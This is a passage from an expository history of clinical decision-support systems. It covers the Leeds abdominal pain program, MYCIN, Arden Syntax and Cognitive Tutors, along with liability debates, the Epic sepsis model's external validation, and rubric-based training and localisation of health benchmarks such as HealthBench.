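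Part of the gain from the form had little to do with medical skill. The team counted a case as an error if the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis, and such cases fell from 14% to 2%. A form with a space for the diagnosis would have raised the score even if the doctors had become no better at diagnosing.

By the team's own figures, the computer still added about eight percentage points. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, report that Friedman and Wyatt later reanalysed the same study and attributed the 27% improvement seen after six months to the form (14%), the feedback (13%) and the computer's advice (1%). The parts exceed the total because of rounding. Both calculations are uncertain because the eight hospitals had followed different designs.

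The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Wellwood, a surgeon who had taken part in the eight-hospital study. It assigned 40 doctors to four kinds of support, and they saw 5,193 patients. Liu and colleagues recalculated the results:

| Support for the doctor | Appendicitis cases the doctor identified | Patients admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Form | 42.4% | 38.2% |
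| Form and program | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Most of the improvement appeared once doctors had the form. Adding the program did not change admissions and made only a small difference to diagnosis. The overall difference in diagnosis fell just short of statistical significance once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The trial found no clear effect on burst appendices or needless operations. But it may have underestimated the program's effect, because doctors who had the computer saw its answer before making their own diagnosis in only 39% of cases.

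Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper form would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. That range is little more than the price of a handheld computer divided by the price of a sheet of paper, and it holds only if the two help patients equally. The trial gives some evidence that they do, but it is only one trial.

De Dombal continued to defend the computer. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared methods of support across 12,506 patients in London and at Airedale. They found that forms with live computer advice worked better than forms alone, but that forms with a computer-based teaching package worked at least as well as those with live advice. This suggests that much of what the program offered was knowledge that a junior doctor could learn and then use without it. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided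 Diagnosis*, criticised the research more harshly for poor trial design and selective reporting, but agreed that patients had done better where the system was introduced. Sutton wanted future work to concentrate on the forms and the feedback.

A hospital that tried to copy the Leeds result by installing the software without the form, the definitions and the monthly meetings would probably have left out the most useful parts.

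### What happened when the systems moved

Hasman identifies two ways in which a new hospital could upset the program's calculations. The first is through differences in referral, which change the mix of patients. In a casualty department that sees everyone with a stomach ache, perhaps 6% of patients have appendicitis and 69% have non-specific pain. A finding that implied a 63% chance of appendicitis in the Leeds series would imply only a 21% chance there, even though the disease and the symptom are the same. The program's answer therefore depends on the mix of patients, which is contextual knowledge.

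Doctors in different places also used the same terms differently, so the frequencies in the database no longer matched what doctors at new sites typed. Hasman thought the program could become dangerous in these conditions, and noted that doctors at new sites needed training before it worked properly.

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. That conclusion goes too far if the forms help, but the program's own accuracy was far below the 91.8% in Leeds.

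Liu and colleagues found the same pattern as in the Scottish result when they combined studies of many diagnostic tools for abdominal pain. The tools did far better where their developers had built them than at independent hospitals. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it, was 8.2 times higher at the home site, with a margin of uncertainty from 3.1 to 14.7. For example, a tool that detects 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of the others has a ratio of 81. Dividing that by 8.2 gives the ratio of a tool that gets only about 76% of each group right.

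Tools also scored three times better when their own developers ran the test. Some of the apparent drop in performance when tools were moved may therefore reflect overly optimistic results from their developers. The review compared different studies with each other, so it doesn't show exactly how much worse any one tool would perform after a move.

Researchers trained neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to recognise appendicitis in patients from Finland and Germany. One network was trained on Finnish cases, one on German cases and others on both. All of them classified the Finnish test patients well, but the network trained only on Finnish cases classified the German patients poorly, which a test in Finland alone would not have shown. The researchers could not tell whether the patients differed or whether the hospitals had recorded them differently, and they advised caution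 with any system developed elsewhere.

More data and newer methods have not removed the difficulty. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) tested models built on data from 430 children in Regensburg on 301 children in Düsseldorf. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen child with appendicitis above a randomly chosen child without it. Their best-balanced model's score fell from 96% to 85%.

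The two German hospitals differed in their patients, treatment and records. Doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 57% of the children in Regensburg and 76% in Düsseldorf. Surgeons operated on 38% in Regensburg and 81% in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf records lacked one of the ultrasound measurements that the models used. The team then retrained the models on all the Regensburg cases and four-fifths of the Düsseldorf ones, and tested them on the remaining fifth. Performance improved but stayed well below the original level.

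These results strongly support local validation, which means testing a system on the deployer's own cases, users and routines before and during use. This testing is slow. For example, the Düsseldorf researchers had to interview families by telephone at least a year after discharge to find out whether children who had avoided surgery had recovered.

### Why MYCIN stayed out of the ward

MYCIN never got far enough for a move to a new setting to cause problems. In the meningitis test, 52 of the 80 ratings of its prescriptions (65%) were favourable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty members. Several of them may have prescribed badly, or good specialists at different hospitals may treat meningitis differently. In the second case, the test partly measured how well Stanford's habits matched those at other hospitals.

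On a real ward, a doctor would have had no prepared case summary and would have had to enter the facts by typing answers to one question after another, which could take half an hour. The program covered only a few kinds of serious infection, so the doctor would first have had to suspect one of those.

Systems that demanded much less also failed to become routine. Hasman calculated that the desktop version of the Leeds program took five minutes per patient, which is too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 a day. Doctors also had to feel they needed help, and those who are very confident in their diagnoses will not stop to consult a computer, however accurate it is. Hasman describes a study of trainees treating fractures who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and right less than 60% of the time.

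Widening a program so that doctors could use it more often did not work either. When the Leeds group tried to add gynaecological disorders and indigestion, performance suffered. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program designed from the start to cover all of internal medicine, cites the Leeds program and MYCIN's meningitis test. The paper says that nobody had successfully adapted a program from a limited field for more general use.

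MYCIN stayed off the wards at least partly for reasons other than accuracy. A hospital would have had to supply its own antibiotic resistance figures, a way to get patient data into the program, and a reason for busy doctors to use the terminal, and no hospital did.

### A system built into a hospital, and rules built to travel

Doctors and engineers at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City developed HELP from the late 1960s as part of the hospital's information system, which already held patients' test results and medications. Its rules ran when new data arrived. If the laboratory reported low potassium in a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low, the system could raise an alert without a doctor having to consult it.

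Hasman thought decision support would be widely used only in systems like this, where staff already store patient data as part of their normal work. HELP spared staff the five minutes of typing. Its records also contained a good deal of contextual knowledge, with no need to interview a specialist, since the drugs and test results in them were the hospital's own.

The disadvantage is that another hospital may not be able to use the potassium rule as written. The rule contains domain knowledge about medicine, but it also has to find the potassium result, and the way it does so depends on how LDS Hospital labels and stores its data.

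In 1989 researchers met at Arden House, a conference centre in New York State, to design a common language for such rules. Arden Syntax became a published standard in 1992. Each rule is a separate module that specifies its input data, the event that triggers it, its logic and the resulting action. The logic is written the same way everywhere, but the instructions for fetching data from a hospital's records go inside curly braces, and the standard leaves their contents to each hospital.

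A line in a shared rule might look like this: `potassium := read last {…}`. The hospital that receives the rule must replace the dots with a query for its own database. People in the field came to call this the curly braces problem. Writing the query requires somebody who knows, for example, that the main laboratory stores potassium under one name and the machine in intensive care stores it under another. If the query includes only the first name, the rule will run without an error and miss some of the hospital's sickest patients.

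Arden Syntax marked where a rule lacked contextual knowledge, although it did not solve the problem of supplying it. MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule included a resistance figure from Stanford with nothing to mark it as local. A hospital deciding whether to trust a borrowed rule is much safer with an obvious gap than with a plausible figure from elsewhere.

### Algebra tutors in Pittsburgh and beyond

For schools, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Cognitive Tutors, programs with rules for the steps a pupil might take in solving a problem, including common mistakes. If a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 15, she has matched a correct rule, but if she writes 3x = 25, she has matched a rule for adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and the tutor can give a hint about that error. Unlike a chatbot tutor, a Cognitive Tutor could respond usefully only to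 steps its designers had foreseen.

The program also estimated how likely the pupil was to have mastered each skill, and used this to choose the next problem. It modeled one pupil's algebra and had no information about her class, such as whether the teacher had been away or how many computers worked.

In the early 1990s, researchers worked with teachers in Pittsburgh's public schools to develop an algebra tutor. They designed it to fit a new curriculum that the teachers were writing, which was based on practical situations. One of the teachers, William Hadley, co-wrote the research. Pupils divided their week between the classroom and the computer room.

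In 1997 the group reported results for about 470 pupils in three Pittsburgh schools. The pupils scored about 15% higher than comparison classes on standardised tests, and about twice as high on tests of the skills that the new course emphasised. As with the Leeds program and its form, it is hard to know which part caused the improvement, because these pupils had the tutor, a new curriculum and teachers who had helped to develop it.

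RAND, an American research institute, tested an algebra tutoring system in 147 schools in seven states. It randomly assigned some schools to use the tutor and its curriculum while the others kept their existing algebra course. The study found no significant benefit in the first year. In the second year, high school pupils with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those without it, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The results for middle school pupils were not statistically significant in either year.

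Longer use by pupils can't explain the second-year result, because it came from a new group of pupils at schools that had already used the tutor for a year. The most likely explanation is that teachers and administrators had spent that year working out how to run the course, although the trial did not establish what they had learned. If that is right, a one-year trial would have tested how quickly schools could adapt to the product more than how well it taught algebra.

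### Who held the contextual knowledge

| System | What the site had to supply | Who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, at home | Case records, shared definitions, final diagnoses | The surgeons and researchers who built the program |
| Leeds program, elsewhere | Trained doctors, completed forms, follow-up of patients | Local doctors and project assistants |
| MYCIN | Resistance figures, patient data, time to use it | Stanford's laboratory for the figures; ward doctors for the rest |
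| HELP | A full electronic record and people to maintain the rules | Staff of the hospital that built it |
| Arden Syntax rules | The queries inside the braces | Whoever understood the hospital's database |
| Cognitive Tutor | Timetables, computer rooms, a teacher's sense of the class | Pittsburgh teachers at first, then each school's own |

Only HELP and the original Leeds program were built by people who worked where the system was used. So even in the 1980s and 1990s, hospitals and schools often adopted systems built by outsiders and had to rely on their own staff for the knowledge the builders lacked.

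In the eight-hospital study, a part-time project assistant did some of that work, helping when doctors were busy, finding out what had happened to each patient, and telling the doctors whether they had been right. Adams and colleagues put the average cost at £3,000 per hospital per year, compared with a single payment of £2,500 for the computer.

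## Who answered for errors before general models

The builders of the first medical expert systems often worked at the same institution as the specialists who supplied the knowledge and the doctors who might use the systems. If one of MYCIN's rules looked wrong, a Stanford doctor could find the person who wrote it. That made mistakes easier to trace, but it didn't settle who should answer for one that harmed a patient.

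Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985) set out the open questions for doctors in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*. Miller was a physician who had helped build INTERNIST-I, Schaffner a philosopher and Meisel a lawyer. They asked when a doctor should use a program at all, what legal status its advice had, how anyone could tell that it was safe, and whether programs could communicate clearly enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings. They thought few if any of these questions had definite answers yet. Over the next few years, legal writers proposed some answers, mostly by analogy with cases about other things that doctors use.

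### The doctor as final decision maker

Most of these writers expected the doctor to remain responsible, because the program only gave advice. Frank (1988), in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, argued that because only a licensed doctor may practise medicine, a doctor who blamed a diagnostic program for a bad treatment would be admitting that she had let a computer practise it. In his view, a profession accepts full responsibility for its misjudgements in return for the right to exclude everyone else. He also thought a court would usually treat the doctor's own judgement as breaking the causal link between the program and the injury.

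Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, borrowed a comparison with navigational charts. A navigator may trust the data on a chart but must still use judgement. Likewise, a doctor could rely on a program to flag certain abnormal test results, but she would have to notice for herself that a patient was unusually susceptible to something the program did not cover.

MYCIN's figure for gentamicin is a hard case under this standard. The figure came from Stanford but wasn't labeled as such, and a doctor at another hospital would have been entitled to trust the program's data. A court might have decided that she had relied on the program reasonably, or that any competent doctor knows her own hospital's resistance rates.

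Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) warned in *Computers in medicine* that a doctor might also be liable for failing to use an available technology, such as a computer program, that reduced the risk to the patient, even if few other doctors had adopted it.

A doctor who had to compensate a patient could try to recover the money from the developer, but Frank thought she would struggle. She would first have to show that the program was defective, and a wrong diagnosis would not be enough, since human doctors also make reasonable mistakes. She would then have to prove that the developer had been careless, because courts generally held suppliers liable without carelessness only for physical injury or property damage, and she had lost only money. A developer who had tested the program carefully and warned of its limits would have a good defence.

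Frank did expect courts to demand more care from developers of "shallow" systems like MYCIN, which had no model of what causes what.

### Tailored programs and programs off the shelf

The injured patient could also sue the developer directly. Her chances would depend partly on whether the court treated the program as a service or a product. People who provide services are normally liable only for negligence. Sellers of products can be liable for a defect even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability. Frank explained that the rule exists because sellers can spread the cost of injuries over many buyers through the price, and that it has little to do with products being more dangerous.

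Frank and most other commentators wanted the classification of an expert system as a product or a service to depend on how closely the supplier worked with the customer. Building a system for its first client was a service because the developer had to study the client's field at length. If the developer then sold the finished program to others, those sales looked more like sales of a product. So the law of the time could already take account of the distance between builder and user, and it would have applied stricter liability to a distant builder.

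Mortimer explained the same idea by comparing programs to suits. She argued that a program made to measure for one hospital should fall under negligence, because the programmer has only one customer and cannot spread the cost. The maker of a program sold in identical copies, like a suit off the rack, should face strict liability. Her analysis was less settled for programs that are ready-made and then altered. She classed MYCIN with the ready-made programs, but also treated programs that doctors use as hybrids of product and service, for which a court would have to choose the standard.

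Liability also depended on the kind of error. If a typist entered 0.69 instead of 0.96, the program would depart from its own design, and Mortimer would apply strict liability. If the design itself was poor, the patient would usually have to show that a better one had been reasonably available, which is close to proving negligence. Mortimer admitted that the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in software.

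If another hospital's copy of MYCIN had used Stanford's resistance figure, the figure would have been a sensible choice for Stanford, not a typing error. The patient's best argument might have been that the supplier had failed to warn the hospital to replace the figure. Mortimer thought an inadequate warning could by itself make a program defective.

A hospital that put in its own resistance figures would have made the program safer for its patients, but it might also have given the supplier a defence. Strict liability, as Mortimer describes it, covered a product that reached the consumer without substantial change. Clarke (1989), in *Property Rights in Knowledge-Based Products and Applications*, noted that buyers might be able to change the rules in a packaged knowledge base, and that even small changes could significantly alter its output.

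The choice of standard could decide the patient's case. Under negligence, she might need an expert witness to find the exact mistake among thousands of pieces of code and data, and to show that somebody had made it carelessly. Mortimer favoured strict liability for mass-produced programs partly for this reason, and partly because suppliers knew the risks better and could insure against them. She also raised the fair objection that strict liability would hold a program that "practices medicine" to a higher standard than a doctor.

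### Whether the specialist could be liable

*Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?* (1990) listed domain experts, knowledge engineers and users among the people who might be liable. *Liability for medical expert systems* considered the liability of people who contribute to, sell or use a system. It suggested that legislators might restrict liability lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from building expert systems.

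The argument for including the specialist among those responsible is that often only the specialist could have recognised a bad rule, since the engineer had no independent way to judge the medicine.

But the specialist never met the patient, and malpractice law normally requires a relationship in which the patient agrees to be treated. Mortimer pointed out that no such relationship exists between a patient and a programmer, and the same is true of the specialist. Clarke described a user consulting the finished system "without reference to either the domain specialist or the knowledge engineer", so by then the specialist could neither correct a misunderstanding nor refuse to advise. Identifying the specialist could also be difficult, because a rule like RULE200 didn't record who had supplied its number.

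It would be fairer to blame the specialist for some errors than for others. If she had forgotten that tetracycline harms young children's teeth, her omission would have been an error at any hospital, and she could have foreseen the harm. But if she had correctly supplied Stanford's resistance figures for use at Stanford, whoever used them elsewhere would be responsible for the mistake.

### The FDA's test of competent human intervention

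The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a draft policy on software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The policy proposed to exempt expert systems intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes this wording, which gives the example of a system whose output someone can check and interpret using clinical judgement and experience.

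A program that suggested an antibiotic to a doctor would pass this test, but one that controlled a drug pump directly would not. The distinction is sensible because a doctor who has time to think can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the patient. It also fitted the legal writers' view that the doctor makes the decision.

However, a competent doctor cannot always check a particular piece of advice. MYCIN's explanations would have let her question its medical reasoning, but she would have noticed that the Stanford figure didn't fit her hospital only if she knew her hospital's own figure and had a reason to compare the two.

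The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005, but a 2016 law revived the idea by exempting some software whose reasoning a health professional can review independently.

### Why so few cases reached court

This was largely theory. Frank knew of no court that had decided in an injury case whether software was a product or a service, and Mortimer found that "computer malpractice" was not an established legal claim.

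A lack of court rulings does not show that the programs were safe. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians, so there was little opportunity for them to harm patients. The Leeds abdominal pain program was an exception, but a patient harmed in a hospital that used it could have brought an ordinary claim against the doctor or hospital without learning that a computer was involved. Many claims also end in settlements, which leave no ruling for later courts to follow.

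The lack of cases does show that nobody had tested the legal theories, including the widespread assumption that the doctor would answer for everything.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

The legal writers were mainly concerned with who would pay. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was more interested in accountability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also calls answerability. An insurer can pay for an injury without anyone explaining how it happened or accepting blame for it.

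In 1996 Nissenbaum argued that computing had made it harder to hold anyone accountable, and identified four barriers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) later applied the four barriers to machine learning.

Helen Nissenbaum called the first barrier to accountability "many hands". We normally blame a person who both caused a harm and was at fault. When designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff have all contributed, it may be hard to find any one person who meets both conditions, even if several of them were each a little careless.

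The second barrier is the belief that bugs are unavoidable, which lets developers treat the resulting harm as bad luck. Mortimer also thought it nearly impossible to remove every bug from a complex program, but concluded that the supplier should therefore warn users and bear the cost. Her argument is better because, even if every large program contains some errors, careful testing might have caught the one that injured a particular patient.

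The third barrier is that people blame the computer, as if it were a moral agent that could be responsible in place of the people who built or used it. Licensing, which Frank discusses, gave doctors a strong reason to avoid this excuse, but a hospital clerk or a bank had no such reason.

Nissenbaum's fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of an owner but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the software does. In the 1980s, Clarke was already advising investors on how to secure property rights in expert systems while liability was still an open question.

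These barriers were lower for a system like MYCIN, which a small group built and nobody sold. They rose once a company could sell copies to hospitals its staff had never visited.

### Suchman's located accountability

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had spent two decades at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, examined the same problem from the designer's side. In *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002), she criticised design done from a "view from nowhere", as though the designers had no particular position and their product would suit every place equally well.

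Suchman's alternative, located accountability, draws on Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science who argued that everyone knows the world from a particular position, and therefore only partly. Suchman argued that designers are responsible for what they build because it comes from their own partial view, so the limits of that view do not excuse them. She also argued that they can build something that works well only by learning about the places where people will use it.

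For MYCIN, Suchman's proposal would have meant labeling the gentamicin figure as Stanford's and asking each new hospital what its own laboratory had found. Nissenbaum's barriers help explain why it is hard to hold someone accountable after an accident, whereas Suchman's proposal might prevent the accident. However, the proposal includes no rule for dividing damages in court, and it is expensive because a supplier with hundreds of hospital customers would have to learn about each one or depend on people who already know them.

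### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, was in this position when it released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model used the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

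Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. It was a fairly simple statistical formula with one purpose, not a general model, but most of the doctors who received its alerts had no connection with the people who built it or the hospitals that had supplied the data. Because the model was proprietary, they could not question it rule by rule as MYCIN's users could.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction software on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the software's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with whether and when each patient met a definition of sepsis.

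The team's main measure, as in the Düsseldorf appendicitis test, was how often the model ranked a patient with the condition above a patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the team found 63%. MedCity News (2021) reported the 63% as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a different measure.

The alerts were a more practical problem. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Only 12% of the nearly 7,000 patients it flagged had sepsis, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already noticed, since the patients it flagged and they had missed made up only about 7% of those with sepsis.

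Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. A code can record that a patient had sepsis during her stay, but a doctor needs a warning before the sepsis becomes obvious.

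The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

Later tests suggest that Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined it with results from other hospitals and found an average of 65%. The results for nine hospitals in one network ranged from 54% to 72%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several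 illnesses at once. A hospital could not have known from a single vendor figure where it would fall in that range.

Some of Epic's other models held up better. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, averaged 79% in independent tests, close to the 80% Epic reported. So a model developed elsewhere can work well in a new hospital.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It used a more flexible statistical method, and Epic could now adjust it using a hospital's own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

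| Version | Who tested it and where | How often it ranked a sepsis case higher |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, three sites | 76–83% |
| First | Michigan researchers, one hospital | 63% |
| First | Independent researchers, nine hospitals | 54–72% |
| Second | Epic, three sites | 83–86% |
| Second | Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 82–92% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four health systems, and this time Epic's own figures were close to the independent ones. But all four had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without that step. The researchers also didn't measure whether it saved lives.

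Even after the adjustment, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system would have had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The model also depended on how quickly each hospital's laboratory worked. It could not give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures, so the table overstates how useful the model would be to an emergency doctor at Michigan.

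According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

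## How general models divided the work of fitting a system to its setting

Epic built its sepsis model for one task and left each hospital to find out how well it worked there. The maker of a general model knows less than Epic did about how customers will use its product. One customer may use the model to choose antibiotics and another to teach algebra. So the maker supplies knowledge that is useful in many settings, and after release other people add the knowledge specific to each one.

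### Specialists who help to train the model

A model maker first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The model learns a lot of medicine from the textbooks, articles and forum posts in that collection, but nobody selects the facts one at a time as MYCIN's team did. In the next stage, post-training, the model maker trains the model on examples of good answers and on scores for answers it has produced.

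Specialists write many of the examples, as well as rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The model produces several answers to a question, a grader checks each one against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers the use of rubrics in both testing and training.

Companies now recruit these specialists in large numbers. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) describes Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They work remotely, at hours they choose, and use detailed rubrics to grade AI on small tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Mercor says its pay averages $86 an hour and its payments to experts total about $2 million a day. If both figures are right, it buys roughly 23,000 hours of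 specialist work every day, whereas PUFF, the lung program built with MYCIN's software, took less than 50 hours of a specialist's time in total.

A doctor who does this work from home may know her own hospital well, but she has little chance to use that knowledge, because her task is about an invented or typical patient and she doesn't know which hospitals will use the model.

Rubrics can preserve more of their history than MYCIN's rules did. *APTER* (2026) proposes a method in which experts sort their criteria by field and skill and give each one a permanent identifier, which stays attached when the criterion is used in a question's rubric. An engineer can therefore trace a score back to the criterion behind it. But the trained model contains no separate entry for that criterion. If the criterion was wrong, the engineer has to correct it and train the model again, whereas MYCIN's engineers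 could just edit one line.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer questions about health, in May 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it, and that it contains 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. According to TechRound, the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation.

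Each criterion is worth up to ten points, and the points are negative if the criterion describes a mistake. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose a user reports chest pain and the rubric has four criteria. An answer earns 9 points for telling the user to call the emergency number, 6 for advising against driving and 5 for asking about earlier heart trouble. It loses 8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An answer that tells the user to call and asks about heart trouble earns 14 of the 20 possible points, for a score of 0.70. If it also suggests waiting, it drops to 6 points and scores 0.30. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero.

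In this example, the advice to call an ambulance is domain knowledge, but the number to call depends on the country. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such local differences matter. They made two Japanese versions of the rubric for each of 79 HealthBench conversations with patients and other lay users. One was a plain machine translation. For the other, GPT-5.5 drafted changes to suit Japanese healthcare, and physicians accepted, rewrote or rejected them.

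One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required a Brazilian emergency number, and 0.84 on the localised one. Of the 54 answers the team collected from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about the emergency call, and 48 met the localised version.

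The team attributed changes in 335 of the 1,022 localised criteria, about a third, to differences in Japanese healthcare, such as its blood pressure guidelines, drugs or health insurance. The share across all of HealthBench may differ, because the team chose some conversations that seemed to need little adaptation and others that seemed to need a lot, and used two AI models to classify the changes. Another 240 criteria needed no change, and 231 changed only in wording. Most of those 471 probably cover domain knowledge, or at least knowledge that Japan shares with the country where the conversation began.

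The 18 models still ranked in much the same order under the translated rubrics. But when the team graded identical answers with both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when they graded unchanged criteria twice. The translation is probably good enough for a company choosing between two models, but it isn't good enough for a Japanese clinic that wants to know which mistakes a model would make with its patients.

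Even the localised criteria describe a country rather than a particular hospital. An outside researcher told Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, that HealthBench concentrates on situations people encounter outside health systems. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, starts from real clinical practice and so comes closer to hospital conditions. But a hospital that wants to test for its own laboratory delays or night-time drug supplies will have to write those criteria itself.

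The points share a problem with MYCIN's certainty factors. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose the weights without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Judging an answer is also difficult. Two physicians who independently checked whether answers met the Japanese criteria agreed 75.6% of the time.

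### Whether this revives knowledge engineering

In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) present their method for producing post-training data as a revival of knowledge engineering. They pair a specialist with a knowledge engineer, who asks follow-up questions, offers counterexamples and asks what would change if some fact were different. The engineer should know enough to follow the specialist, but not so much that the questions become pointless. Zou and Xu record the conversation and turn it into written examples of reasoning for training a model.

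Their starting point is close to Feigenbaum's belief that specialists know more than they realize. A specialist writing alone skips steps that feel obvious, and another person can notice what is missing.

They tested the method on judgements about fiction, acting as the specialist and the engineer themselves. They produced 20 examples through conversation, and the specialist wrote 20 more alone. Three AI models rated both sets without knowing which was which. The conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning was, compared with 1.30 for the solo examples. The difference is very large, but it is not surprising that a transcript of two people thinking aloud reads more like thinking than an essay does.

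The conversations and the solo examples were almost equal at bringing out unstated assumptions, scoring 2.85 and 2.88. This measure was the closest to the old aim of knowledge engineering. Zou and Xu suggest that they may have defined it poorly, or that their specialist was unusually good at explaining herself. The solo examples contained more information. The experiment involved one pair of people and one field, so it can't show whether the method works elsewhere. It also rated the examples without testing a model trained on them.

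The comparison with knowledge engineering is fair as far as the interviews go. But Zou and Xu complain that in much of the industry, project managers with no experience of the field often write the rules for annotators, who must then fit complicated judgements into fixed labels. They base this on interviews and practitioners' accounts, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

An important part of MYCIN's development was that a specialist could see which rule had produced bad advice, change it and rerun the patient's case. A specialist who contributes a conversation to post-training also supplies domain knowledge, as MYCIN's specialists mostly did, but she may never see how the model uses it. She therefore has less chance to find out whether the model learned it correctly.

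### Adapting a model after release

Engineers use the term "domain adaptation" for fitting a general model to a field or setting. There are four main methods, and a single product often combines them.

| Method | Who usually does it | What it can change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The integrator, or sometimes one teacher or doctor | The model's role, tone and limits, and any facts short enough to write out | Guarantee that the model will follow them |
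| Retrieval | The integrator builds the search and the deployer supplies the documents | Which facts the model has in front of it | Supply what nobody wrote down, or notice that a document is out of date |
| Further training | The integrator or another specialist team | Habits that affect every answer, such as format, vocabulary and skill at a task | Replace single facts reliably, or leave earlier safeguards intact by default |
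| Tools and permissions | The integrator connects the tools and the deployer decides what to allow | What the system can look up and what it can do | Give the model better judgement |

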